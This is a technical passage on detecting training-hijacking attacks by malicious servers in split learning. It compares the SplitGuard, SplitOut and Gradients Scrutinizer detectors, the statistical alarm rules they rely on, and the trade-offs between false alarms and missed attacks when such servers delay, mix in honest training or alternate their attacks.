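The best rule depends on how many scores arrive before the deadline. With only one, it is the single-score trigger. Xie and colleagues credit Pollak and Krieger with proving that this rule has the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it happens, for a given false-alarm rate. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, extended the theory to longer deadlines. Their statistic for a deadline of $m$ scores adds up the likelihood ratios for every starting time that would still allow a successful alarm. Writing $\Lambda_t$ for $f_1(x_t)/f_0(x_t)$, it is

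$$\Lambda_t+\Lambda_t\Lambda_{t-1}+\dots+\Lambda_t\Lambda_{t-1}\cdots\Lambda_{t-m+1}.$$

The threshold depends on the most recent scores, because strong evidence still inside the window makes it worth waiting for one more score. Tajer and Heydari prove that this rule has the highest success probability averaged over possible starting times. For the worst starting time, they prove only an upper limit on this probability.

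CUSUM can do badly when the deadline is very short. For a deadline of two scores, a shift of 1 and an average run length of about 100, the probability of success at the worst simulated starting time was 19.2% for the proposed rule, 17.6% for a single-score trigger and 9.9% for CUSUM. At an average run length of about 20, the three probabilities were nearly equal.

With a longer deadline, the chance of success again depends on whether the deadline exceeds $\log(\gamma)/D$. Tajer and Heydari prove that if the deadline stays longer than this by a fixed proportion, a version of their rule with a constant threshold succeeds with probability approaching 1 as $\gamma$ grows. In their simulations with shorter deadlines, success became less likely as $\gamma$ grew.

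Moving averages have useful guarantees here. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, studied satellite-navigation receivers, which must warn the user within a fixed time when the signal becomes unreliable. Their rule raises an alarm when $S_m$, the total evidence in the last $m$ observations, reaches a threshold $h$. If observations are independent, the probability of missing the deadline is at most

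$$P_1(S_m<h),$$

where $P_1$ means that all $m$ are attacked. The reason is simple: when the deadline arrives, the window contains exactly the $m$ attacked observations, so a rule that has missed the attack must have a total below $h$ at that moment. The probability of a false alarm within any stretch of $n$ observations is at most

$$1-\big[P_\infty(S_m<h)\big]^{n}.$$

For normal scores with a shifted mean, the total evidence increases with the average of $z$, so these results apply to an ordinary moving average with the right threshold. Egea-Roca and colleagues cite a proof that the moving average is then the best version of CUSUM restricted to the last $m$ observations. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021) also describes a result that the two perform equally well as the permitted false-alarm probability approaches zero.

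The next table applies the bounds to independent normal scores, with a false positive rate of at most 1% over 92 scores. The moving average uses a window as long as the deadline.

| Deadline | Shift | Attacks missed by a single-score trigger | Attacks missed by a moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scores, 100 batches | 2 | 63% | at most 0.4% |
| 10 scores, 100 batches | 1 | 97% | at most 70% |
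| 20 scores, 200 batches | 1 | 93% | at most 22% |
| 30 scores, 300 batches | 1 | 90% | at most 4% |

For this false-alarm requirement, $\log(\gamma)/D$ is about 4.6 scores for a shift of 2 and 18 for a shift of 1. The moving average becomes reliable at roughly these numbers of scores. Correlated SplitGuard scores would need a longer window for the same protection.

The leakage sets the deadline as a number of batches, whereas the theory is stated in terms of the number of scores. A detector that scores every batch gets about ten times as many scores before the deadline as SplitGuard does at $P_F=0.1$. It can therefore match SplitGuard even if each of its scores carries only a tenth as much evidence, as long as the scores' errors are independent.

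## Attacks that start late or mix in honest training

Most of the measured detection rates are for servers that attack at full strength from the first batch. A more careful server could wait before attacking, blend the attack with honest training, or alternate between the two. A policy that works well against plain FSHA can do much worse against a server that uses these tactics.

### Averaging the two objectives

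The simplest blend is a weighted average of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_f+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is FSHA's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the honest classification loss, and $w$ is the attack weight. Plain FSHA has $w=1$. With a lower weight, the labels influence the gradient through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, so fake batches produce somewhat different gradients and the SplitGuard score rises.

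Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitGuard against an even average, $w=0.5$, in 100 runs per dataset. Every policy detected every run. These are the average alarm times in batches, converted from shares of an epoch:

| Policy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fast* | 14 | 26 | 23 | 109 |
| *Avg-10* | 103 | 103 | 109 | 109 |
| *Avg-20* | 206 | 206 | 203 | 203 |
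| *Voting* | 300 | 291 | 368 | 313 |

On MNIST, *Voting* detected the mixed attack after 0.32 of an epoch, compared with 0.55 for plain FSHA. This doesn't mean the mixed attack is easier to detect, because the researchers probably stopped the vote after six low groups here and not in their tests of plain FSHA. Ten scores take about 100 batches to arrive and twenty take about 200, so the times in the table seem to leave out the warm-up. Without the warm-up, the thirtieth score arrives at about batch 300, when a vote that stops after six low groups would end.

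The CIFAR-10 attacks came closer to escaping than the perfect detection rate suggests. An alarm at batch 368 corresponds to about 37 scores, or more than seven groups, so roughly one group in five must have reached 0.9. If the groups were independent, about 3% of such attacks would escape by producing fewer than six low groups out of ten.

Scores under the mixed attack also tended to rise during the epoch, because wrong labels matter more as the model learns the honest task. Waiting helps against plain FSHA because honest scores rise while attacked scores stay low, but under the mixed attack both rise. The mixed scores were still clearly below 1 when *Voting* raised its alarm, but the experiment covered only the first epoch, so it doesn't show how high they would rise with more training.

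Erdoğan and colleagues consider mixing in honest training a concern only when the client shares its labels, since otherwise the server can't compute the classification loss. That seems too optimistic, because in U-shaped split learning the client still sends the server a gradient of this loss. A dishonest server could backpropagate that gradient through the middle layers, as an honest one would, and average the result with its attack gradient.

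Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitOut against the same even average, with 1% of the client's data as reference and a majority vote over ten verdicts. Over 100 runs per dataset, it detected all the attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 98% of those on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average, the alarm came at batch 11 on MNIST, 27 on Fashion-MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, whereas plain FSHA triggered it at about batch 10 on all four. Two misses in 100 runs are compatible with a true miss rate from 0.2% to 7%.

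### What mixing costs the attacker

Honest training pulls the client's layers away from the features that the server's decoder can turn into images. In the SplitGuard experiments, the server's reconstructed images looked random at an attack weight of 0.01. At 0.5, they were hard to tell apart from those of the full attack, though Erdoğan and colleagues weren't sure whether this would hold for other datasets and networks. In the SplitOut experiments, the even average produced visibly worse images than plain FSHA.

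Those images show what the server had when the client stopped, so they don't reveal what mixing would cost an attacker that nobody interrupts. Fu and colleagues measured this. They gave the honest gradient 80% of the weight, and also tested a server that alternates between ten honest steps and ten attack steps. Both attacks used a more stable variant of FSHA, so the unmixed version of that variant is the fairest comparison. The table gives the SSIM without detection:

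| Dataset | Unmixed attack | 80% honest gradient | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.699 | 0.434 | 0.532 |
| CelebA | 0.678 | 0.378 | 0.591 |
| ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.204 | 0.261 |

Mixing in honest training made the attacker's reconstructions much worse for photographs but only slightly worse for handwritten digits. On MNIST the SSIM didn't fall, although the mean squared error rose from 0.111 to 0.179. A client with simple images therefore can't rely on mixing to spoil the attack.

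Gradients Scrutinizer detected the 80% mixture on all four datasets. The SSIM at the alarm was at most 0.111, so the server had recovered almost nothing. On MNIST and CelebA, the gradients at first resembled an honest server's and only later resembled those of FSHA. Fu and colleagues explain that the classifier learns faster than the discriminator, so the classifier's gradients shrink sooner and the attack gradients come to dominate the mixture. An attack with constant mixing weights can therefore look to the client like one that started late, and a client that checked only once, early on, could miss it.

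Gradients Scrutinizer detected this mixture more easily over time, while SplitGuard's scores drifted toward honest values. The experiments used different weights and learning rates, but the detectors also use different gradients. As a classifier improves, its gradients shrink on correctly labeled batches and grow on wrongly labeled ones. Gradients Scrutinizer uses only correctly labeled batches, where the attack becomes more prominent as the honest gradients shrink. SplitGuard compares correctly labeled batches with wrongly labeled ones, and the honest part of the mixture increases the contrast between them.

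### Attacks that begin in the second epoch

In another SplitOut experiment, the server trained honestly for one epoch and started FSHA in the second. Erdoğan and colleagues ran each setting 50 times. They don't name the dataset in the results, but the alarm times fit one of the CIFAR datasets, where one batch is 0.13% of an epoch.

The next table shows the results when the client built its reference collection from second-epoch gradients. "TP" is the true positive rate, "FP" is the false positive rate, and "Alarm" is the average number of batches into the second epoch.

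| Data used for reference | One verdict: TP | FP | Alarm | Majority of ten: TP | FP | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 64% | 6 | 96% | 0% | 35 |
| 10% | 94% | 6% | 18 | 68% | 0% | 72 |
| 25% | 92% | 2% | 24 | 44% | 0% | 92 |
| 50% | 88% | 2% | 27 | 38% | 0% | 127 |
| 75% | 82% | 0% | 69 | 28% | 0% | 123 |
| 100% | 78% | 0% | 76 | 24% | 0% | 91 |

With 1% of the data, the vote was clearly worthwhile because it removed a 64% false positive rate and missed two attacks in 50. With all the data, a single verdict already caused no false alarms, so the vote only reduced detection, from 78% to 24%.

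The vote misses late attacks that never produce six outliers within ten batches. Many hijacked gradients in late attacks looked normal, unlike those in attacks that started with the first batch. With all the data as reference, 11 of the 50 attacks produced no outlier verdicts. Another 27 produced at least one but never a majority, assuming both windows judged the same runs.

The attacks also seem to have differed from one another. If every hijacked gradient had the same independent chance of being an outlier, a 78% detection rate over an epoch of single verdicts would put that chance at about 0.2%. A majority would then almost never form, but one formed in 12 runs. So a minority of attacks probably produced dense clusters of outliers, while the rest produced few or none. A longer window would not help detect attacks that produce so few outliers.

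Adding reference data made detection worse with both windows, probably because hijacked gradients stand out less from a larger collection. For attacks that began with the first batch, the same extra data had mostly reduced false alarms with little loss of detection. A client that tuned SplitOut only on early attacks could therefore choose a large collection and a majority vote, the combination that caught 24% of late attacks.

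The age of the reference collection matters even more. When the client used 1% of its data from the first epoch to judge the second, SplitOut flagged all 50 honest runs, with or without the vote. SplitOut's main results, where it stopped few or no honest runs, use this setting. A client that left it running into the second epoch would abandon every honest server on this dataset.

SplitOut did much better with a larger first-epoch collection. With half the data and a majority of ten, it caught every late attack and stopped no honest runs, raising the alarm on average about 20 batches into the second epoch. Erdoğan and colleagues conclude that complete detection without false alarms is possible for late attacks but takes more data than for early ones. The result needs to be replicated, because this part of the table contains errors. Some majority-of-ten alarms appear at the first batch, which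 is impossible, and several entries for a collection built from both epochs are identical to those for the first epoch alone, including the standard errors.

Nobody seems to have shown how well FSHA works when it starts late. The published attacks start with an untrained client, and Erdoğan and colleagues note that success against a partly trained one is not guaranteed. They add that a server that waits is harder to detect but has less time to attack.

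Erdoğan and colleagues don't test SplitGuard against an attack that starts after a period of honest training. They call the first epoch the hardest time to detect an attack and treat their results as a lower bound for later epochs. This is reasonable if the server has attacked from the start, since an honest model's scores improve with training. But it doesn't follow for a server that has just begun attacking, because the old honest gradients keep SplitGuard's score high. If an attack started with the second MNIST epoch, hijacked gradients would take about 920 batches, nearly a full epoch, to make up half of the fake set. *Voting* makes its only decision in the first epoch, so it could not detect this attack.

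### Attacks that come and go

An intermittent attack puts hijacked and honest gradients into the same window, so the formula for a moving average's response to a late attack applies here too. With honest scores of 0.98, attacked scores of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.9, the average raises an alarm once attacked scores fill more than 21% of the window. A majority vote on single scores needs more than 50%, however low the attacked scores are. If the attacked scores are 0.85, the average needs 62%, while the vote still needs just over half.

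The length of the window relative to the bursts also matters, even if the detector judges every batch correctly. If a server alternates between ten batches of attack and ten of honest training, a window of ten batches contains only outliers at the end of each burst. A window of 20 always contains exactly ten outliers, and because a tie counts as honest, it never raises an alarm.

Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting a moving average's window to the length of the shortest burst the user expects. In their simulations, bursts lasted five to ten observations and shifted the mean by one standard deviation. The moving average did better with a window of five than with a window of ten. CUSUM restricted to recent observations did better with ten, because it uses only the most suspicious stretch within its window and can leave out the honest scores before the burst.

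Short, weak bursts are hard to catch with any rule. When Sokolov and colleagues allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm in any ten observations, the best of four rules detected 42% of the bursts before they ended. This rule was a moving average that can raise an alarm before its window is full, using adjusted thresholds for the first few observations. The ordinary moving average detected 38%. For bursts of seven to 15 observations, with a 1% chance of a false alarm over 15 observations, the best rule detected 58%.

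Some rules can't detect a very short burst. A majority vote over ten scores needs six outliers, so a burst of five can't trigger it. Tajer and Heydari give a similar example in which the evidence from each observation is capped. With a strict enough false-alarm requirement, CUSUM had essentially no chance of detecting the change within two observations, because two observations couldn't raise its statistic to the threshold.

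However, FSHA can't succeed in one short burst. It needs about 1,000 iterations even for simple images, so a server that attacked ten batches at a time would need about 100 bursts. If a detector had an independent 42% chance of catching each burst, it would catch at least one of the first five 93% of the time. The bursts may not be independent, since an attack that evades the detector once may evade it again, but the client still gets many chances to detect the attack.

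With SplitGuard at $P_F=0.1$, an attack burst of ten batches contains one fake batch on average, and 35% of such bursts contain none. SplitGuard's cumulative gradient sets also blend the bursts with the honest periods between them, so rapid alternation should look much like an even mixture, though Erdoğan and colleagues didn't test this.

Gradients Scrutinizer detected the alternating attack on all four datasets, with an SSIM of at most 0.113 at the alarm. For this test, Fu and colleagues checked the score at every step instead of using their standard ten-step sliding window, so the result doesn't show how that window would have performed against ten-step bursts. They also present the result as score curves, which don't give a detection rate over many runs.

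They attribute the detection mainly to the fitting error, which measures how far the gradient similarities deviate from a smooth curve over the whole run. If the similarities jump by 0.2 between honest and hijacked blocks, the best smooth curve passes roughly halfway between the two levels and misses by about 0.1 at every step. That error is large enough to keep the detection score near its minimum, even during the honest blocks. The fitting error therefore detects the same alternation that would dilute a long moving average.

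### When the score stops carrying information

Every policy depends on a score that differs between honest and hijacked training. Fu and colleagues showed that a malicious server can evade SplitGuard's score. A different policy wouldn't help the client against such an attack, because policies use only the scores.

This limit has an exact form. A policy amounts to a list of score sequences that lead to an alarm. Its true positive rate is the probability of getting a sequence on the list during an attack, and its false positive rate is the probability of getting one in honest training. So for any policy,

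$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\le \max_A\big|P_{\text{attack}}(A)-P_{\text{honest}}(A)\big|,$$

where $A$ can be any set of score sequences. The right-hand side is called the total variation distance. If an attacker makes the scores follow the honest distribution exactly, it is zero, and *Fast*, *Avg-k*, *Voting* and CUSUM all stop attacked runs exactly as often as honest ones. Lowering the false positive rate then lowers the true positive rate by the same amount.

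Changing the score does help. The two passive detectors, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut, both caught the attack that evades SplitGuard. Erdoğan and colleagues ran SplitOut alongside SplitGuard in this test and gave SplitOut only the batches with true labels, so a client can use both detectors in the same training run.

Gradients Scrutinizer also gets some protection from combining three measures. Fu and colleagues found cases in which a single measure failed. The set gap and the overlapping ratio did worst on MNIST against an attack that made the discriminator depend on the labels, while the fitting error did worst on CIFAR-10 against the more stable variant of FSHA. The combined score still detected both attacks. But they chose its constants with their own evasive attacks in mind, so an unanticipated attack would be a harder test. Erdoğan and colleagues similarly warn that SplitOut might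 miss a hijacking attack that doesn't rely on aligning features, because its gradients might not look like outliers.

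## Setting the threshold, the window and the response to an alarm

A client has to make most of these choices before training starts, when it knows its own data but has not received any gradients from the server. Its best evidence at that point is a simulation of honest training on its own machine.

### Calibrating on simulated honest runs

If the client knows the architecture of the server's layers, it can train a copy of the whole network on its own data, as in SplitOut. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend this for SplitGuard too. The client sees which raw values $S$ honest training produces and adjusts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ until those values map close to 1. It can then use a stricter threshold, such as 0.95.

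They don't explain how to get from recorded scores to a particular false positive rate. One way is to treat each simulated run as a single observation:

1. Simulate $n$ honest runs, each as long as the real monitoring will last.
2. For each run, record the lowest value that the policy would compare with the threshold. This is the lowest single score for *Fast* and the lowest $k$-score mean for *Avg-k*. For *Voting* with ten groups, use the sixth-lowest group mean.
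3. Set the threshold at the lowest of these $n$ values.

An honest server then causes a false alarm only if the real run produces a lower value than all $n$ simulations. If real training behaves like the simulations, each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the probability of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$. Nineteen simulated runs are enough for a 5% false positive rate, and 99 for 1%. The method allows for correlated scores and slow starts because both occur in the simulated runs.

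Simulating these runs is a lot of work for a client that joined split learning to save computation. The client could simulate only the first few hundred batches, where honest scores are lowest, or divide the runs among several clients. It also needs to check the threshold against attacks, for example by running FSHA against itself on public images. If some attacked runs stay above the threshold, the client needs to find a better score or accept a higher false positive rate.

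A client that doesn't know the server's architecture can guess it. Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitOut with a wrong guess, in which the client simulated a network with 1.8 million parameters while the real one had 3.3 million. With 75% of the data as reference and a majority of ten verdicts, SplitOut still caught every attack in 50 runs per dataset. It stopped no honest runs on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, two of 50 on CIFAR-10 and three of 50 on CIFAR-100. With the right architecture and the same settings, it stopped no honest runs on any of the four datasets. Both networks were ResNets, so a less similar guess could give worse results.

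Gradients Scrutinizer needs no copy of the server's layers. Fu and colleagues chose its constants so that the set gap and the fitting error contributed about equally, then placed the threshold between honest and attacked scores on Fashion-MNIST. When the architecture is unknown, Erdoğan and colleagues suggest setting SplitGuard's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to small values by hand, since extreme values make the score jump suddenly or never come close to 1.

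Calibrating through a trial run with the real server on public images isn't safe, though it looks easier. If the server hijacked the trial, the client would record attacked scores as its honest baseline.

### Warm-up, fake batches and randomized labels

Each setting involves a compromise:

| Setting | Benefit of a higher value | Cost of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up index $N$ | Fewer low scores from an untrained model | More time for an attack that starts at once |
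| Fake-batch probability $P_F$ | More scores before the deadline | Less data for training, more wrong labels |
| Share of randomized labels $B_F$ | A clearer difference between fake and regular batches | Fake batches are easier for the server to recognize |
| Threshold $T$ | Detects weaker attacks | Stops more honest runs |
| Window length $k$ | Less influence from a single bad score | A later first decision |

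The deadline, meaning the batch $D$ by which the client wants an answer, ties three of these together. A policy that needs $k$ scores requires

$$P_F \ge \frac{k}{D-N}.$$

With $N=50$ and a deadline at batch 300, *Voting* needs a $P_F$ of 0.2 to collect its fifty scores. This is enough only on average, so the client should leave some margin. If it can't spare that much data, it has to use fewer scores.

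Accuracy gives little reason to keep $B_F$ low. With $P_F=0.1$, Erdoğan and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 accuracies of 50.4% to 53.7% after one epoch across six values of $B_F$, compared with 50.4% without fake batches. They consider lower values mainly for concealment, because a server has more trouble noticing an unusual batch when only four of its 64 labels are wrong.

However, a low $B_F$ also weakens the score. SplitGuard counts every example in a fake batch as fake, including those with correct labels. Fu and colleagues found that with 16 wrong labels out of 64, some honest scores on CelebA fell into the range of FSHA scores. They fixed this by sorting gradients by example instead of by batch, which kept honest scores well above FSHA's even when only 5% of the examples were fake.

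The concealment is also unreliable. SplitSpy, which looks for individual mislabeled examples, kept its scores in the honest range at every $B_F$ that Fu and colleagues tried. Keeping the labels private makes this evasion harder but doesn't rule it out, because one label-inference attack they describe recovers 97.5% of the labels after an epoch. A client that runs SplitGuard may as well randomize every label, keep the real labels private, and use a second detector against servers that recognize fake batches.

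### Threshold and window

For *Fast*, SplitGuard's $\alpha$ and threshold are really one setting. With $\beta=1$, a score is below $T$ exactly when

$$S<\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{T}{1-T}.$$

At $\alpha=7$, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 moves the limit from 18 degrees to 24. Lowering $\alpha$ to about 5.2 at a threshold of 0.9 has the same effect. The client can therefore keep $\alpha$ unchanged and choose $T$ from its simulated runs. For averages, $\alpha$ also affects how much one low score counts, so the client needs to set $\alpha$ before calibrating.

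The client should calibrate the threshold separately for each window length it considers. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) describes a design procedure that a client could copy. The engineer first chooses an average run length and the size of shift that the chart must catch quickly. The engineer then uses a table to find the weight $\lambda$ that detects that shift soonest, and checks how the chart performs against other shifts.

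For an average run length of 500, the best $\lambda$ is between 0.12 and 0.15 for a shift of one standard deviation, and about 0.36 for a shift of two. By the rule $\lambda=2/(k+1)$, these values correspond to windows of roughly 12 to 16 scores for the smaller shift and four or five for the larger. The figures assume independent, normally distributed observations, so they apply better to detectors that score each batch separately than to SplitGuard. Still, by these figures, a window of fifty is long unless the client expects a very weak attack.

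A client can compare candidate policies by plotting the share of simulated attacks each one catches against the share of honest runs it stops. *The diagnostic accuracy of quality control rules* (2024) does this for clinical laboratories, with each rule as a point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The plot doesn't show delay, so a split-learning client should write the average alarm time next to each point. The client should also retest the best candidate on simulated runs that weren't used in the comparison, because the best of twenty candidates on one set of runs probably did better than the others partly by luck.

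### Low scores from a model that has not learned yet

Once training starts, the client has to decide whether a low SplitGuard score comes from an attack or from a model that has not learned enough yet. Erdoğan and colleagues propose comparing the model's normal accuracy $A$ with $A_F$, its expected accuracy on a fake batch, using the formula given earlier. On MNIST, with $A=0.98$, four wrong labels in a batch of 64 ($B_F=0.0625$) and ten classes, this gives

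$$A_F=0.98\times0.9375+\frac{0.0625\times0.02}{10}\approx0.919.$$

The model should get about four fewer images right in a fake batch, so an honest server should already produce a visible difference. The client then acts as follows:

- If the score is high, it keeps training.
- If the score is low and $A_F$ is close to $A$, it raises $B_F$ and perhaps $N$. If $B_F$ is already 1, it waits.
- If the score is low and $A_F$ is well below $A$, it stops.

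The formula needs a small correction if the client follows the advice to change every selected label to a different one. A wrong guess then matches the new label with probability $1/(L-1)$, not $1/L$. The gap becomes

$$A-A_F=B_F\,\frac{LA-1}{L-1},$$

which is exactly zero for a model that guesses at random, instead of the one percentage point in the earlier example.

Erdoğan and colleagues don't specify how large the gap has to be. A client can use simulated runs to find the gap at which honest scores become reliably high. The published policy tests didn't include this check, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would have prevented. If slow starts caused most of the false alarms on CIFAR-10, the check could have prevented many of them.

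The check also gives the attacker an opening, because the client needs an estimate of $A$. In U-shaped split learning, a hijacking server could send poor outputs to the client's last layers, so that the model looks untrained and the client keeps waiting. Erdoğan and colleagues mention that the estimate could also come from training the full network locally, or from a linear classifier attached to the client's own layers, which gives a lower bound. Local training is safer because its estimate doesn't depend on the server. In every case, the client should stop accepting "not learned yet" as an explanation at the deadline $D$.

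### How far to trust a false positive rate

When a policy raises no false alarms in 100 honest runs, its true false positive rate $r$ could still be about 3%. At that rate, 100 clean runs in a row would happen about 5% of the time, since

$$(1-0.03)^{100}\approx0.048.$$

By the same reasoning, 50 honest runs without an alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to almost 6%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a researcher needs about 300 such runs. The result for *Voting* on CIFAR-10, two false alarms in 100, is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

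These limits apply only to runs like those in the experiment, and most experiments lasted one epoch. A policy with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm in each epoch would stop 18% of honest runs over ten epochs and 64% over fifty.

Several clients multiply the chances of a false alarm. At 2% per client, 100 independent clients raise at least one false alarm with probability

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx87\%.$$

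For Gradients Scrutinizer, Fu and colleagues recommend that a client that detects an attack warn the others. If all of them stop at the first warning, most honest collaborations of this size will fail. Keeping that failure rate at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per client, which no published experiment is large enough to confirm. In practice the alarms may not be independent, because clients that train later inherit a partly trained model and slow starts should mostly affect the first few.

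The group could instead require six alarms before everyone stops, which would happen by chance only 1.5% of the time. But a server that attacked a single client would not trigger that rule, so each client still needs the right to leave on its own. Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that clients who trust each other pool their gradients and make one decision, which avoids the 100 separate chances of a false alarm. They also suggest letting one client run SplitGuard for the group. This saves training data, but a server that identified this client could treat it honestly and attack the rest.

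The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 servers are malicious and the policy catches every attack, which gives 100 correct alarms. With a false positive rate of 2%, the 9,900 honest servers cause 198 false alarms, so 34% of alarms are correct. With a rate of 20%, they cause 1,980 false alarms, and 5% of alarms are correct.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify stopping. If $q$ is the share of malicious servers, stopping costs less than continuing when the harm still to come exceeds the cost of a lost run by a factor of at least

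$$\frac{(1-q)\,r}{q}.$$

This factor is about 2 for the policy with a 2% rate and about 20 for the one with a 20% rate.

### Stopping, retesting and combining rules

Stopping permanently is the simplest response to an alarm and limits the leak best, but any false alarm then ends an honest run. If the client investigates each alarm and resumes when it finds nothing, the average run length becomes a more useful measure. Xie and colleagues point out that its reciprocal is the rate of false alarms when the procedure restarts after each one. A policy with an average run length of 330 scores would interrupt an honest MNIST run about once every three and a half epochs.

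Clinical laboratories have long used a two-stage response. *Westgard Rules* describes the original procedure, in which a measurement more than two standard deviations from the mean is only a warning. Staff then inspect the data with stricter rules to decide whether to reject the run. Westgard QC now advises laboratories to abolish the two-standard-deviation limits, even as warnings, because they add too much noise to the daily routine. With 92 independent, normally distributed scores per epoch, a lower limit at two standard deviations would produce about two false warnings in every honest epoch, so a split-learning client would need a stricter warning limit.

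A retest helps only if it adds new evidence. Suppose an alarm is right 34% of the time, and an independent second test catches every attack and wrongly confirms 2% of false alarms. When both tests agree, the alarm is right 96% of the time. The next SplitGuard score can't serve as the second test, since it reuses nearly all the same gradients. The client has better options:

- **Apply another detector to stored gradients.** This exposes no further data, and the server can't change gradients it has already sent. SplitOut needs a reference collection for this, and Gradients Scrutinizer needs the gradient of each example.
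- **Continue with public images.** The client empties its gradient sets, leaves its own layers unchanged and sends public images of the same kind with real and fake labels. The server learns nothing new about the private data. The test fails if the server notices the switch and behaves honestly until it ends, so the client shouldn't pause visibly first.

There seem to be no published tests of either option as a response to an alarm.

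If the client resumes after an alarm, it can make the restarted rule more sensitive. Lucas and Saccucci do this by starting the average halfway between its normal value and the alarm limit, because a process is more likely to be off target just after an alarm. For $\lambda=0.1$, this cut the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.3 observations to 6.9, while the average run length before a false alarm fell only from 500 to 468.

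The client can also run a fast rule and a slow rule together. Lucas proposed such a scheme in 1982, in which a CUSUM catches small shifts and a single-score limit catches large ones sooner. The single-score limit has to be loose, or it will cause most of the false alarms. Lucas and Saccucci recommend a limit of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations when it is combined with an exponentially weighted average. For normal scores, a limit 4 standard deviations below the mean stops 0.3% of honest runs over 92 scores, compared with 12% for a limit at 3.

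ASTM's *control charting in the laboratory for multiple instruments* reports that combined Shewhart-CUSUM charts do better than sets of runs rules. A combined chart still needs a long enough average run length. An example in SAS's *XCHART Statement* has an average run length of 111 observations. A chart with that average would stop more than half of honest MNIST runs, which have 92 scores each.

Another problem with a loose fast limit in SplitGuard is that an untrained honest model and a hijacked one both produce raw values near zero, so lowering the limit doesn't separate them. The fast rule becomes useful only after honest scores have risen. Lucas and Saccucci also advise against the combined scheme for data with occasional outliers, and suggest ignoring one extreme observation and raising an alarm at two in a row. This would suit SplitOut better, since each verdict uses a new gradient.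 If 0.5% of honest verdicts were wrong and the errors were independent, two consecutive outliers would occur in about 2% of honest CIFAR-10 epochs. Real errors cluster, so the rate would be higher.

### Two clients

Consider a clinic with very sensitive patient photographs and a manufacturer with pictures of its products. The manufacturer has booked expensive computing time, so a lost run costs it a lot. Neither knows the server's architecture, so both use SplitGuard with $N=50$, $P_F=0.1$ and every label in the fake batches randomized. Both think 1% of servers are malicious.

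This example assumes that the detection policies perform as they did on CIFAR-10, and the other inputs are invented. The clients run the attack on themselves with public images to estimate how quickly a malicious server does harm. They estimate that it does almost none by batch 100. By batch 550, it has done 60% of the possible harm to the clinic, whose patients' diagnoses leak early, and 10% of the possible harm to the manufacturer. The retest passes 90% of honest servers and catches 90% of attacks, and the attacks it misses continue to the end of the run. Losses are measured in units of one lost run.

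| | Clinic | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from full exposure | 50 | 5 |
| Expected loss with no detector | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| *Fast*, stopping at the alarm | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| *Voting*, stopping at the alarm | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| *Fast*, then a retest | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The clinic should use *Fast*. An alarm is right only 5% of the time, so stopping is justified if exposure is more than 20 times as bad as a lost run. For the clinic, it is 50 times as bad. The clinic should stop sending private images at the first alarm and resume only after a convincing retest. If it has no retest it can trust, it should leave for good. If the server disclosed its architecture, the clinic could switch to SplitOut and expect an alarm around batch 10.

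Stopping at every *Fast* alarm would give the manufacturer four times the expected loss of having no detector. *Voting* suits it better. Acting on a *Voting* alarm is worthwhile if exposure is at least twice as bad as a lost run, and for the manufacturer it is five times as bad. *Fast* with a retest has the same expected loss as *Voting* but would interrupt one honest run in five. *Voting* makes its only decision by the end of the first epoch, so the manufacturer needs a new rule after that. It could empty the gradient sets at the start of each epoch and hold another vote, with a threshold calibrated for the whole planned run.
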